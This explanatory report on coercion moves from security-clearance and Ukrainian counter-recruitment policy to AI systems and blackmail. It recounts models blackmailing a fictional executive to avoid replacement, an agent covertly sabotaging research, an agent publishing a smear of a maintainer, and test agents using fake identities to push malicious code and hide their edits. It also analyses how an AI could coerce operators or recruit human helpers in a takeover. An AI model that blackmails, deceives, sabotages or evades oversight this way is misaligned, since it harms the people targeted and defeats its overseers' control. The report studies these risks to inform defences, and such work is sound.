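The 1995 order did not remove the risk of job loss for everyone. Until 2011 the armed forces could still discharge openly gay service members, so a gay officer could keep his clearance but lose his career if someone exposed him. The order also isn't good evidence that leniency reduces coerced spying, since Herbig's figures show that known cases had already become very rare in the 1980s. It does suggest that the government could drop the penalty without an obvious disaster. Someone who can safely tell the security office he is gay may still be hiding it from his parents.

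### Ukraine's hotline and chatbot

Most clearance rules reach only people the government already monitors, but Russian handlers recruit teenagers, pensioners and job seekers, so Ukraine has to reach anyone with a phone. In 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) began a new phase of its national campaign, described in *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026). The campaign illustrates four common recruitment scenarios and warns that Russian agents may pose as employers, volunteers, police or romantic partners. It asks people to report offers of easy money and odd requests, such as photographing a building or delivering an unknown parcel, to a free phone line or a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man."

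This advice suits people who don't realise someone is recruiting them. A teenager who has agreed to buy materials from a builders' shop may not think of it as sabotage, but can recognise the request if a poster describes it. The campaign also gives people someone to call before the handler has any leverage over them.

The SBU says Russia was behind more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, and that investigators solved 249 and prevented 84. If the total includes the prevented attacks, the authorities stopped at most 28 percent. The SBU credits the public with helping to expose agents, but it doesn't report how many calls or messages it received, so we can't tell how many of the 84 attacks were prevented because of a tip or how many callers had been threatened.

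Ukrainian officials told The Irish Times that recruitment of children was falling slightly as more young people reported suspicious approaches. But more reports could also mean more approaches, and recruitment may have fallen because handlers moved on to other targets. Yuliia Khymeryk, a journalist in Odesa, said school lectures on the subject felt like a formality and that many children needed an adult they trusted.

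The SBU urges people to report before they commit a crime. Ukraine's treason law exempts citizens who voluntarily report a foreign handler, but only if they have done nothing to carry out the handler's task. Someone who has already painted graffiti or burned a car for a handler has less reason to report, even though the handler can now blackmail him.

### Does leniency bring people forward?

NCIS attributed part of the rise in sextortion reports to its own publicity, but the figures don't show whether better-informed sailors were more likely to report the same threat. The American directives also require regular training, including a military counterintelligence course within 90 days of arrival and every 12 months after that. Attendance records don't show whether people who took the course would report a threat.

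The evidence on leniency is stronger, but it comes from other fields. In 1978 the US Justice Department began offering leniency to companies that confessed to fixing prices, with prosecutors deciding each case. About one company a year applied. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation, and applications rose to more than one a month. The comparison with a blackmailed sailor is limited, because companies have lawyers to assess the risks and fear that a rival will confess first. Still, predictability seems to have mattered. SEAD 4 is more like the 1978 policy than the 1993 one, because adjudicators take a voluntary report into account but promise nothing.

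Pilots have had a more predictable arrangement since the 1970s. They can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The regulator first tried to run the program itself, but pilots didn't trust it because it could ground them. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation workers. The program doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and most people would probably be less ashamed of missing an altitude than of a sex tape.

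An employer could make a similar promise about sextortion, such as taking no action over a legal sexual image if the person reports the threat before complying. It couldn't reasonably promise this to someone who had knowingly exchanged pictures with a child. But the South Carolina prisoners' victims thought they might have done that, so the employer would also need to explain that the supposed girl is often made up.

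Leniency is harder to offer after someone has betrayed secrets, but governments have tried it. Anthony Blunt, a British art historian who had spied for the Soviet Union while working for MI5, repeatedly denied it under questioning from 1951 onwards. He confessed in 1964 after the Attorney General offered him immunity. MI5 also had a new witness against him by then, so the offer may not have been the only reason. Blunt had spied out of conviction rather than fear of blackmail, and most of the secrets he gave away were about 20 years old by the time he confessed.

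## Have AI systems tried to coerce people?

AI systems have written blackmail threats, but the documented cases with no human blackmailer involved come from experiments with fictional victims. Twice in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) put pressure on real people, though there is no public sign that either agent offered to keep a secret in return for obedience. Criminals have also used AI systems to help with extortion.

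### The fictional executive

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test of its newest model, Claude Opus 4. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2025), describes the test. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read internal emails showing that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left the model two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

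A month later, Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, where the target was an executive called Kyle. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail raised an ethical problem, then blackmailed him anyway.

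The researchers acknowledged that the experiment was artificial. They had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and they said real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection.

No real person received these threats, because Kyle existed only in invented emails. A run counted as blackmail if the model sent a threat. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving, and they blackmailed executives*, part of the check was a text search for the right email address and threatening words. The 96 percent therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4 sent a threat in that situation, not how many executives would have given in.

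A real executive would have had choices that the experiment left out. He could easily have met the demand by cancelling the shutdown that afternoon, and the model could have checked that he had done so because it would still be running. But he could then have asked a colleague to switch the system off the next morning, and the threat gave the company good reason to do that. He would still have had to worry about a message reaching his wife in the meantime, and some people might have given in for that reason alone. An experiment that put a real person with a real secret in his place would be hard to justify.

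### Training the blackmail away

Anthropic's later models did much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the company's tests of this kind, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which gave the models little guidance for situations where they could send emails and use other tools on their own. The researchers think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

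The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the rate down to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well.

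After the advice training, one model's reasoning included blackmailing Kyle and telling the company's leaders about his affair as options, but the model rejected both and accepted the shutdown.

Models that pass the test can still be unsafe, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test, misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

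### Other developers' models

*From 8B to Frontier*, a self-published 2026 study, reran the experiment on 22 models from nine developers. The study ran each version 100 times and used another AI model to classify the responses. The table compares the 2025 figures with some of the study's results from runs without added safety instructions.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate, Anthropic's 2025 study | Blackmail rate, *From 8B to Frontier* |
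|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | – | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | – | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | – | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – | 99% |

By 2026, some developers had largely removed the behaviour in this test, but others hadn't. Smaller differences in score mean little, since the same model, GPT-4.1, scored 11 points higher in one study than in the other.

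The details of the test set-up can greatly change how often a model resorts to blackmail. Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed in 95 percent of runs in Anthropic's study but in 41.5 percent of runs in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026). When Hryszko changed only how the instructions described the model's relationship with the people around it, the rate fell to 19 percent. In a study by Gomez that Hryszko summarises, giving ten models an outside channel for raising concerns cut the average rate from about 39 percent to about 1 percent.

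Direct instructions also affect how often the models resort to blackmail. Telling them not to jeopardise human safety reduced the rate from 95 to 10 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 99 to 64 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other instructions can increase it. In earlier work by the same authors, the rate for Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 18 to 68 percent when they told it that every strategy was acceptable, including the use of personal information.

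The threats also varied in quality. Llama 3.1 70B made its threat openly. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B sometimes posed as another employee and hinted at the affair, mentioning Kyle's wife by name. The paper calls this more sophisticated, and it would be easier to deny. But a hint may be less useful to a blackmailer, because a busy executive could miss it or not understand what he was supposed to do.

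### Did the models know it was a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 of its runs and refused to blackmail anyone. A reader of *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that the lowest scores might partly reflect models' ability to recognize tests, and the authors agreed that more realistic instructions would be worth trying. A model that refuses because it has recognized a test might not refuse at a real company.

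There is evidence for that worry. Hryszko notes that models in the 2025 study blackmailed more often when their reasoning treated the situation as real. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed about 55 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and under 7 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was a test.

However, suspecting a test doesn't always stop a model from misbehaving. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research laboratory, where it objected to an experiment. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't say so. Suspicion didn't obviously restrain it, but there were too few runs to conclude more.

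A model could also make no threats in 100 runs by chance, even if its true rate were as high as 3 percent. That rate would apply to the test scenario, and even with a widely used system, few real users would give it both a shutdown notice and proof of an affair.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software. In February 2026 he rejected a change proposed by an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on the internet. Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the change be involved, and Shambaugh had written up this task to help beginners learn.

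The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story," in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity, and protecting "his little fiefdom." Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked through his past work, searched for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact.

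This wasn't blackmail. The agent had no secret to threaten Shambaugh with. It published its accusations without warning and didn't offer to remove them if he accepted the code, so he had nothing to gain by giving in. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, while Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls it retribution. It could have been both, since public shaming can punish someone and press him to change his mind.

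Shambaugh kept the request closed. He replied to the agent publicly and spent hours that day writing his own account, hoping to get the truth out before the accusations spread. He found the agent's anger "funny, almost endearing," but wrote that the appropriate response was terror. The agent apologised, then kept sending code to other projects. The matplotlib maintainers later decided the proposed improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

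The post still had some effect. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post directly. People who comment on such a story aren't typical readers, and none of them had any say over matplotlib. But if he had been applying for a job that week, a careless recruiter might have believed it. (The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and apologised.)

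### What if he had had something to hide?

Shambaugh says he was unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked, and he realised that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might turn up at his house. He had removed his details from the websites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and he had time to write a careful reply.

He thinks the same attack would work today against the right person. In his first post, he asks how many people would send $10,000 in Bitcoin if they got a text message that included intimate details of their lives and threatened to expose an affair. He also imagines a false accusation reaching someone's family with a fabricated picture.

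These are his guesses, and his own case can't test them because he risked no clearance or salary, his dispute was already public, and the other maintainers supported his decision. Vassall had none of those advantages in Moscow. A closer test would be a case in which an agent contacts someone with a real secret before publishing anything, but nobody has documented one.

### How much did the operator do?

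The agent's operator, the person running it, came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator claimed to have sent the agent only very short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me," and not to have read the post before it went up. After people complained, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

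The operator published what was supposedly the agent's personality file. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down or let humans intimidate it, but also not to be an "asshole." It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator claimed not to know when some lines had appeared.

Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without anyone directing or approving it. He puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 percent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 percent.

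His best evidence is that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, published the attack eight hours in, and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. That makes a human impostor unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an operator could have typed one angry sentence and let the agent do the rest. Other evidence makes that less likely without ruling it out. The agent wrote in public comments that it was given guidance only after the attack. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble, and the post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising closely. The operator's own denial is weaker evidence, because the operator is anonymous and has good reason to play down their part. The denial is also unclear, because it includes the line "I did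 tell it what to say or how to respond," where the context suggests that the writer left out the word "not."

The difference may not matter much at first to the person under attack, since the accusations are just as public either way. It matters more for deciding what to do next, because a human operator can fear the police, get bored, or switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be switched off, and its account soon became inactive.

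### False identities in a British test

The second case came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

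In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI tools to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

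The agent used deception and social pressure rather than blackmail. AISI doesn't report that the agent threatened to reveal anything about the maintainer, and the false identities could work only while the maintainer believed they were real people. But the demand was closer to sabotage than anything in Shambaugh's case. A maintainer who approves malicious code uses legitimate access to damage a system that other people depend on, much as a coerced insider would.

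The maintainer risked little by refusing, since no picture or secret was at stake. Maintainers are also expected to review strangers' code with suspicion, and other people could see the exchange. A maintainer who had more to lose, or who was tired and working alone, might have decided differently.

People have used similar pressure successfully. In 2022, several accounts that investigators later suspected were fake complained that the volunteer maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, was too slow, and urged him to share control. He had publicly mentioned his poor mental health. He gradually gave more responsibility to a helpful contributor known as Jia Tan, who hid a back door in the software in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer found it by luck that March. The campaign needed no threats, but it took around two years of work under a false name, whereas AISI's agent acted within about three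 days.

AISI is cautious about what its own incident means. Its staff had given the agents unusual freedom and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The maintainer was a real person, but the institute can't yet tell when the agent was treating the people it contacted as real and when it was treating them as part of a fictional exercise.

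### Criminals who use AI

An AI system can help a criminal blackmail people without deciding to blackmail anyone itself. The best-documented case is in a threat report that Anthropic published in August 2025. A criminal used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into the systems of at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the organisations paid, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

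Claude did much of the work that would once have needed a team. It searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped decide which data to steal. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes. This was blackmail, because the criminal offered silence in return for money. But a person started the operation and stood to receive the money, and the targets were organisations, which have lawyers and insurers and don't feel shame as an individual does. Anthropic closed the accounts involved. Its report doesn't include the number of victims who paid, so the case shows that AI can help make credible threats on a large scale, but not how well those threats worked.

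The same report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams. Its makers advertised Claude as good at writing emotionally intelligent messages. The tools could help someone with poor English flirt convincingly, which is how a sextortion attempt often begins. But romance scammers usually want victims to send money out of affection, so the number of users doesn't measure how many people used the bot for blackmail.

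The clearest use of AI in individual sextortion is to fabricate the picture. In February 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky killed himself after someone sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000, according to his family. In cases like his, or those of the airmen threatened with fabricated images, a person could still have chosen the target and made the threat, and used AI only to make the image.

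The FBI warned in December 2025 about criminals who alter photographs from social media to make it look as if they have kidnapped someone, and then demand a ransom from the family. Relatives can expose this false threat of violence by reaching the supposed victim. Someone threatened with a fabricated sex video can't end the threat as quickly, because proving that the video is fake doesn't stop the blackmailer from sending it.

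## What would change if an AI were the blackmailer?

Nobody has documented an AI system blackmailing an operator, so a comparison with human blackmailers has to start from how people respond to human threats and what AI systems can already do. An AI system would have some advantages over a scammer or a spy, but nearly all come with a drawback.

### Many targets and constant contact

The KGB spent about eight months persuading one lonely clerk to hand over his first document. An AI system could hold thousands of such conversations at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines powerful AI running as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. People would limit it too, since an operator who wants a night to think will still take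 the night, however fast the blackmailer thinks.

AI also makes it easier to find out what a target fears. National Law Review's *AI-Powered Sextortion* cites a Wall Street Journal report about a stranger who added several members of a family, including a teenager, to a group chat and posted what looked like AI-generated explicit images of one of their relatives. The scammers had used AI tools to work out from public information who was related to whom. A supervisor who asks whether the blackmailer knows any names, as the supervisor in Myers's article did, will more often be told yes.

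But a campaign against many people is easier to notice. NCIS learned of the Philippine scam partly because Facebook saw sailors and Marines reporting similar accounts. An AI system could write every message differently, which would defeat a spam filter, but it couldn't easily stop 20 operators at one plant from telling each other about the messages.

Constant contact also helps and harms the blackmailer. Like the handlers in Ukraine, an AI system could stay in touch throughout the act, and it could reassure one target and hurry another, depending on how each replied. However, *Traces of Abuse* points out that short exchanges protect sextortionists, because every further message is another chance to make an incriminating mistake. A blackmailer who talks to a target all day gives up that protection. If the AI system runs on a company's servers, the company may also have a record of the conversation.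 (A model running on the blackmailer's own machine leaves no such record with a company.)

### Fabricated pictures

An AI blackmailer could fabricate a picture instead of waiting for a target to do something compromising. The FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* warned about such fakes in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

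HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) reports on a newer survey of over 7,200 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. More than 4 percent said someone had made such images of them, and just under 4 percent said someone had threatened to share them. The two surveys cover different countries, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the problem has grown, but the threats are no longer rare.

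There is some evidence that blackmail with AI-altered pictures works. Magyar Nemzet's *Egyre több férfi válik intim zsarolás áldozatává* (2026) reports that Hungary's media regulator says blackmailers have successfully pressured victims with such pictures in several cases. The regulator thinks the pressure comes from the victim's fear, whether or not the picture is genuine. It gives no success rate. The number of people who asked its hotline for help fell from 150 in 2024 to 128 in 2025, though the regulator believes that most victims stay silent.

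AI-generated sexual images cost almost nothing to make. Infobae's *Cualquiera puede ser víctima* (2026) describes an unprotected database of more than a million AI-generated files, most of them pornographic, that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found in October 2025. Analysts linked it to two image-editing services, which then suspended operations. The database shows how many such images people make, but not how many they use for blackmail.

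Blackmail with a fake image can also leave the victim with a real secret. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes offenders who use synthetic images to coerce children into making real ones, paying, or giving access to sensitive information. Similarly, an operator who secretly pays or hands over a document to suppress a fake picture could then have something real to hide from his employer.

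On the other hand, abundant fakes make paying less worthwhile. According to the same review, some offenders threaten only to create a fake. If anyone with a public photograph of the target can make a fake in minutes, paying one blackmailer doesn't stop the next. In the cost model, a target complies only if complying reduces the chance of exposure, and here it may barely reduce it.

Fakes also make denials more believable, even when the video is genuine. Researchers call the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fabricated the liar's dividend. In an experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that falsely calling genuine political footage fake could discredit it. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* adds that experts have sometimes failed to settle whether a recording was real, and that detection software has proved unreliable.

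Courts have been harder to fool. Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes lawyers trying a "deepfake defense" in cases such as Guy Reffitt's prosecution over the attack on the US Capitol. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* reports that such attempts have failed. But a blackmail target usually has to convince a spouse or a commander, not a jury. A spouse may believe his denial because she trusts him, or disbelieve it because the picture confirms what she already suspected. Falsely calling a real video fake would be risky for a clearance holder, because he could lose his clearance over the lie even if he wouldn't have lost it over the video.

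In the three-country survey, 69 percent of adults who had experienced abuse involving fabricated images blocked the person responsible, 57 percent reported the person to the platform, and 52 percent turned to friends or family. These figures are higher than in Thorn's survey of young people, and one reason may be that people find it easier to talk about a picture that isn't real. However, the comparison is rough because the newer three-country survey covers adults, many of whom had fake images made or shared without ever receiving a threat.

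Among victims of fake pictures and videos, 88 percent of women and 71 percent of men responded negatively, and 87 percent of all victims described some lasting harm. One American man reacted differently, telling the researchers that someone had tried to blackmail him with fake pictures "and I just laughed." Another respondent's friend saw a fake video and believed it showed her until they talked.

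No published study seems to compare how often people comply when the material is fake and when it is real, and Umbach and colleagues describe research on fabricated intimate images in general as limited. If fakes do frighten fewer people, they are still cheap enough to be useful to a blackmailer with thousands of targets, but less useful to one who needs a particular operator to comply.

### Would a target trust an AI's promise?

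Human blackmailers have trouble convincing targets that they will publish if the target refuses and stop if the target obeys. An AI system might do better at both. Someone could set it up to release a file at midnight unless a certain signal arrives, with no other way to cancel. The release would be automatic, so the target couldn't hope that the blackmailer would decide publication wasn't worth the trouble. A system with a fixed rule to delete the file after the target complies once might also be more dependable than a scammer who still needs money.

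However, the target would have to know that the rule existed. A message saying "I am a program and nobody can stop me" wouldn't prove it, because a human scammer in Lagos or Manila could send the same message. Even if the AI system let the target inspect its code, the target couldn't tell whether another copy was running elsewhere with different instructions.

Copies of the material are a bigger problem for the target when the blackmailer is an AI system. Human blackmailers can copy files too, but an AI system might run as many separate copies, each with access to the same video. A promise of silence from one copy doesn't bind the others or the person who controls them, and a developer might later change or replace the system. A careful target would therefore put very little trust in an AI system's promise to stop.

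*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* shows how people may respond to a machine that treats them unfairly. It used the strongest extortionate strategy from an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, in which students often gave up money to punish it. This time the researchers told some players that their opponent was a computer, and some games lasted 500 rounds instead of 60. In long games where players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. Perhaps people see no point in punishing a program that can't feel ashamed or learn to be fair.

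That result suggests people might defy an AI blackmailer less than a human one. But the players had no secret to protect and couldn't call anyone to have the program switched off. An operator can report the threat, which punishes the blackmailer much more than refusing to cooperate does in a game.

### Distance and alarm

The KGB could hold Vassall in a Moscow flat, but an AI system can't physically restrain a target itself. It could pay people to visit the target, but each of them would be another person who might reveal the blackmail.

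An AI blackmailer may also be unable to check what the operator did. If it can see only messages, it has to rely on the operator's word or a photograph, as Russian handlers did with the boys who filmed a fire and then put it out. With access to a plant's monitoring data, it could detect within seconds that a pump had stopped. If it could also send commands, it might not need the operator. It would need blackmail mainly where it could monitor the equipment but not control it, or where the final step had to be done by hand.

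A criminal's demand for $500 is alarming but familiar, whereas an AI system's demand that an operator switch off a cooling pump suggests that something has gone badly wrong and that other people may be receiving similar messages. Many operators would find such a threat easier to report than an ordinary webcam scam, because the report would be a warning that could save lives as well as an embarrassing admission. The operator's employer would also have more reason to take the threat seriously and overlook the affair.

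Alarm could also deter a frightened operator from calling security, because he might believe that the AI system is reading his phone and will know at once if he does. An AI system might instead avoid causing alarm by posing as an ordinary scammer and asking for money or a harmless document first. The agent in AISI's hacking exercise invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, so this use of a false identity is plausible. The disguise would be much less convincing once the supposed scammer asked for a safety system to be disabled.

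A failed threat could also have worse consequences for an AI system than for a person. A scammer who is reported loses one account and tries someone else, but the developer of a reported AI system may be able to read its records, switch off every copy and change the next version. An AI system with plans beyond this one act would have good reason to avoid that risk. The argument is weaker for a stolen or freely downloadable model running on machines that no developer controls.

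### One recruit against one report

To illustrate how much approaching many people helps a blackmailer, suppose that 5 percent of threatened operators comply, 20 percent report the threat and 75 percent do neither. These rates are invented. The blackmailer threatens operators one at a time and has to stop as soon as one reports it.

People who neither comply nor report only delay the outcome, which depends on whether someone complies before anyone reports. The chance of that is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 percent. Contacting more people doesn't improve these odds, because each person is four times as likely to report as to comply.

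If the two-person rule applies, both people must comply. Suppose the blackmailer threatens one pair after another and the two members of each pair decide independently. The chance that both comply is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The chance that the blackmailer gets a compliant pair before a report is therefore 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.36), or about 0.7 percent. Requiring a second person makes success almost 30 times less likely.

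An AI system could instead threaten 20 people at once. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of complying and a 20 percent chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The chance that nobody reports is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 percent, so the blackmailer will probably find a recruit but will almost certainly be discovered. The chance that someone complies and nobody reports is only 0.8 percent. If the 20 people work in ten fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair comply is about 2.5 percent.

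These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens if the employer acts on only one report in four, perhaps because the rest look like spam or a bad joke. It also shows what happens if 9 percent comply and 1 percent report in half of workplaces, while 1 percent comply and 39 percent report in the other half. Compliance still averages 5 percent and reporting 20 percent, but everyone the blackmailer threatens works in the same place.

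| Assumption | One at a time: complies before an effective report | Pairs, one at a time: both comply before an effective report | 20 at once: at least one complies | 20 at once: no effective report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 20% | 0.7% | 64% | 1.2% |
| Employer acts on one report in four | 50% | 2.5% | 64% | 36% |
| Workplaces differ | 46% | 14% | 52% | 41% |

The two-person rule suffers most when workplaces differ. It assumes that a second person is an independent check, but two colleagues may fear the same harsh commander or distrust the same security office. The blackmailer has a fair chance in a workplace where hardly anyone reports, and almost none in the other kind. (Colleagues can also influence each other in the employer's favour. Once one person reports, a warning to everyone else should bring in more reports.)

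The rule also assumes that both approvers are human. If a plant lets an AI system give one of the two approvals, and that system is the blackmailer or under its control, the blackmailer needs to coerce only one human. The chance of success goes back up from 0.7 percent to 20 percent.

A report prevents sabotage only if someone can act on it in time. If the sabotage takes ten minutes and the security office can't respond until the next morning, the blackmailer can threaten all 20 people and ignore the reports. The 64 percent chance that at least one complies then matters more than the 1.2 percent. But only people at work can carry out the sabotage. If five of the 20 are on shift, the chance that at least one complies falls to 23 percent.

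Complying in this example also means carrying out the act properly after agreeing to it. If only half of those who agree do so, the chance of getting at least one working act from 20 people falls from 64 to 40 percent. Nobody has measured the compliance rate for sabotage, and 5 percent may be much too high. At half a percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent if 20 people are threatened at once, and to about 2 percent if people are threatened in turn.

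### Could an AI use coerced people as its hands?

Several writers on AI risk expect that a hostile AI would need people for physical tasks and could blackmail some of them into helping. Holden Karnofsky gives one of the more detailed versions in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines a huge population of AI systems trying to overpower humanity. People can switch off their servers, so the systems first need property that is safe from shutdown. They recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy land in their own names so that the authorities notice nothing unusual. The AI systems might also gain further options by threatening political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AI systems.

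Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a shorter case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways for an AI system to get help, and compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The South Carolina prisoners did roughly that with smuggled phones. Their case also shows the limits of the comparison, because their outside helpers mostly collected and moved money, and several ended up in court.

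Amodei calls the lack of a physical body the best counterargument to the idea that AI systems could seize control. He replies that they could take over existing robots or build new ones, and that people already do many things for someone they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate people or "simply pay" them.

In all of these arguments, payment is a serious alternative to blackmail. An AI with money could hire a stranger to rent a warehouse, and the stranger would have no grudge and no reason to call the police. Russian handlers in Ukraine usually tried money first. Blackmail would make most sense against people whose role a hired stranger couldn't easily fill, such as an operator with rare access or the head of a company. But those people tend to have lawyers, security staff or reporting rules, which make them harder to blackmail.

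*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* objects that Karnofsky's scenario seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of the real world. Coerced people would add a good deal to that messiness, because some would misunderstand their instructions, tell their spouses, or fail to do what they had agreed to do, such as rent a warehouse.

Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that human reluctance also restrains companies, governments and armies, because they depend on workers who can refuse an order, expose it or leave. He thinks this restraint disappears once an institution is fully automated. His argument concerns human leaders who misuse automation, but it applies here too. A plant with five workers has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong than a plant with 200, and each of the five is worth more to a blackmailer.

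Karnofsky doubts that early warning signs would be enough to stop a takeover, because people in revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. But an operator's report of blackmail is a much more specific warning than general unrest, because he can supply the messages, the demand and the name of the equipment. Whether the report helps stop a takeover depends on whether people act on it before the AI system has a safe place to run.

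### One act or years of work

Opening a valve once takes a few minutes, but power stations, mines and chip factories have to be kept running for years. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, concerns how many people that would require. They discuss "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI systems that could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median guess is 50 years.

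Cotra also asks about an intermediate stage, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do. The earpieces would reduce the need for training, and the cameras would make it much easier to check whether people obey. Lee accepts that something like this is possible in theory but thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because many jobs are scattered around the world. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there breaks down. He also doubts that people would put up with it.

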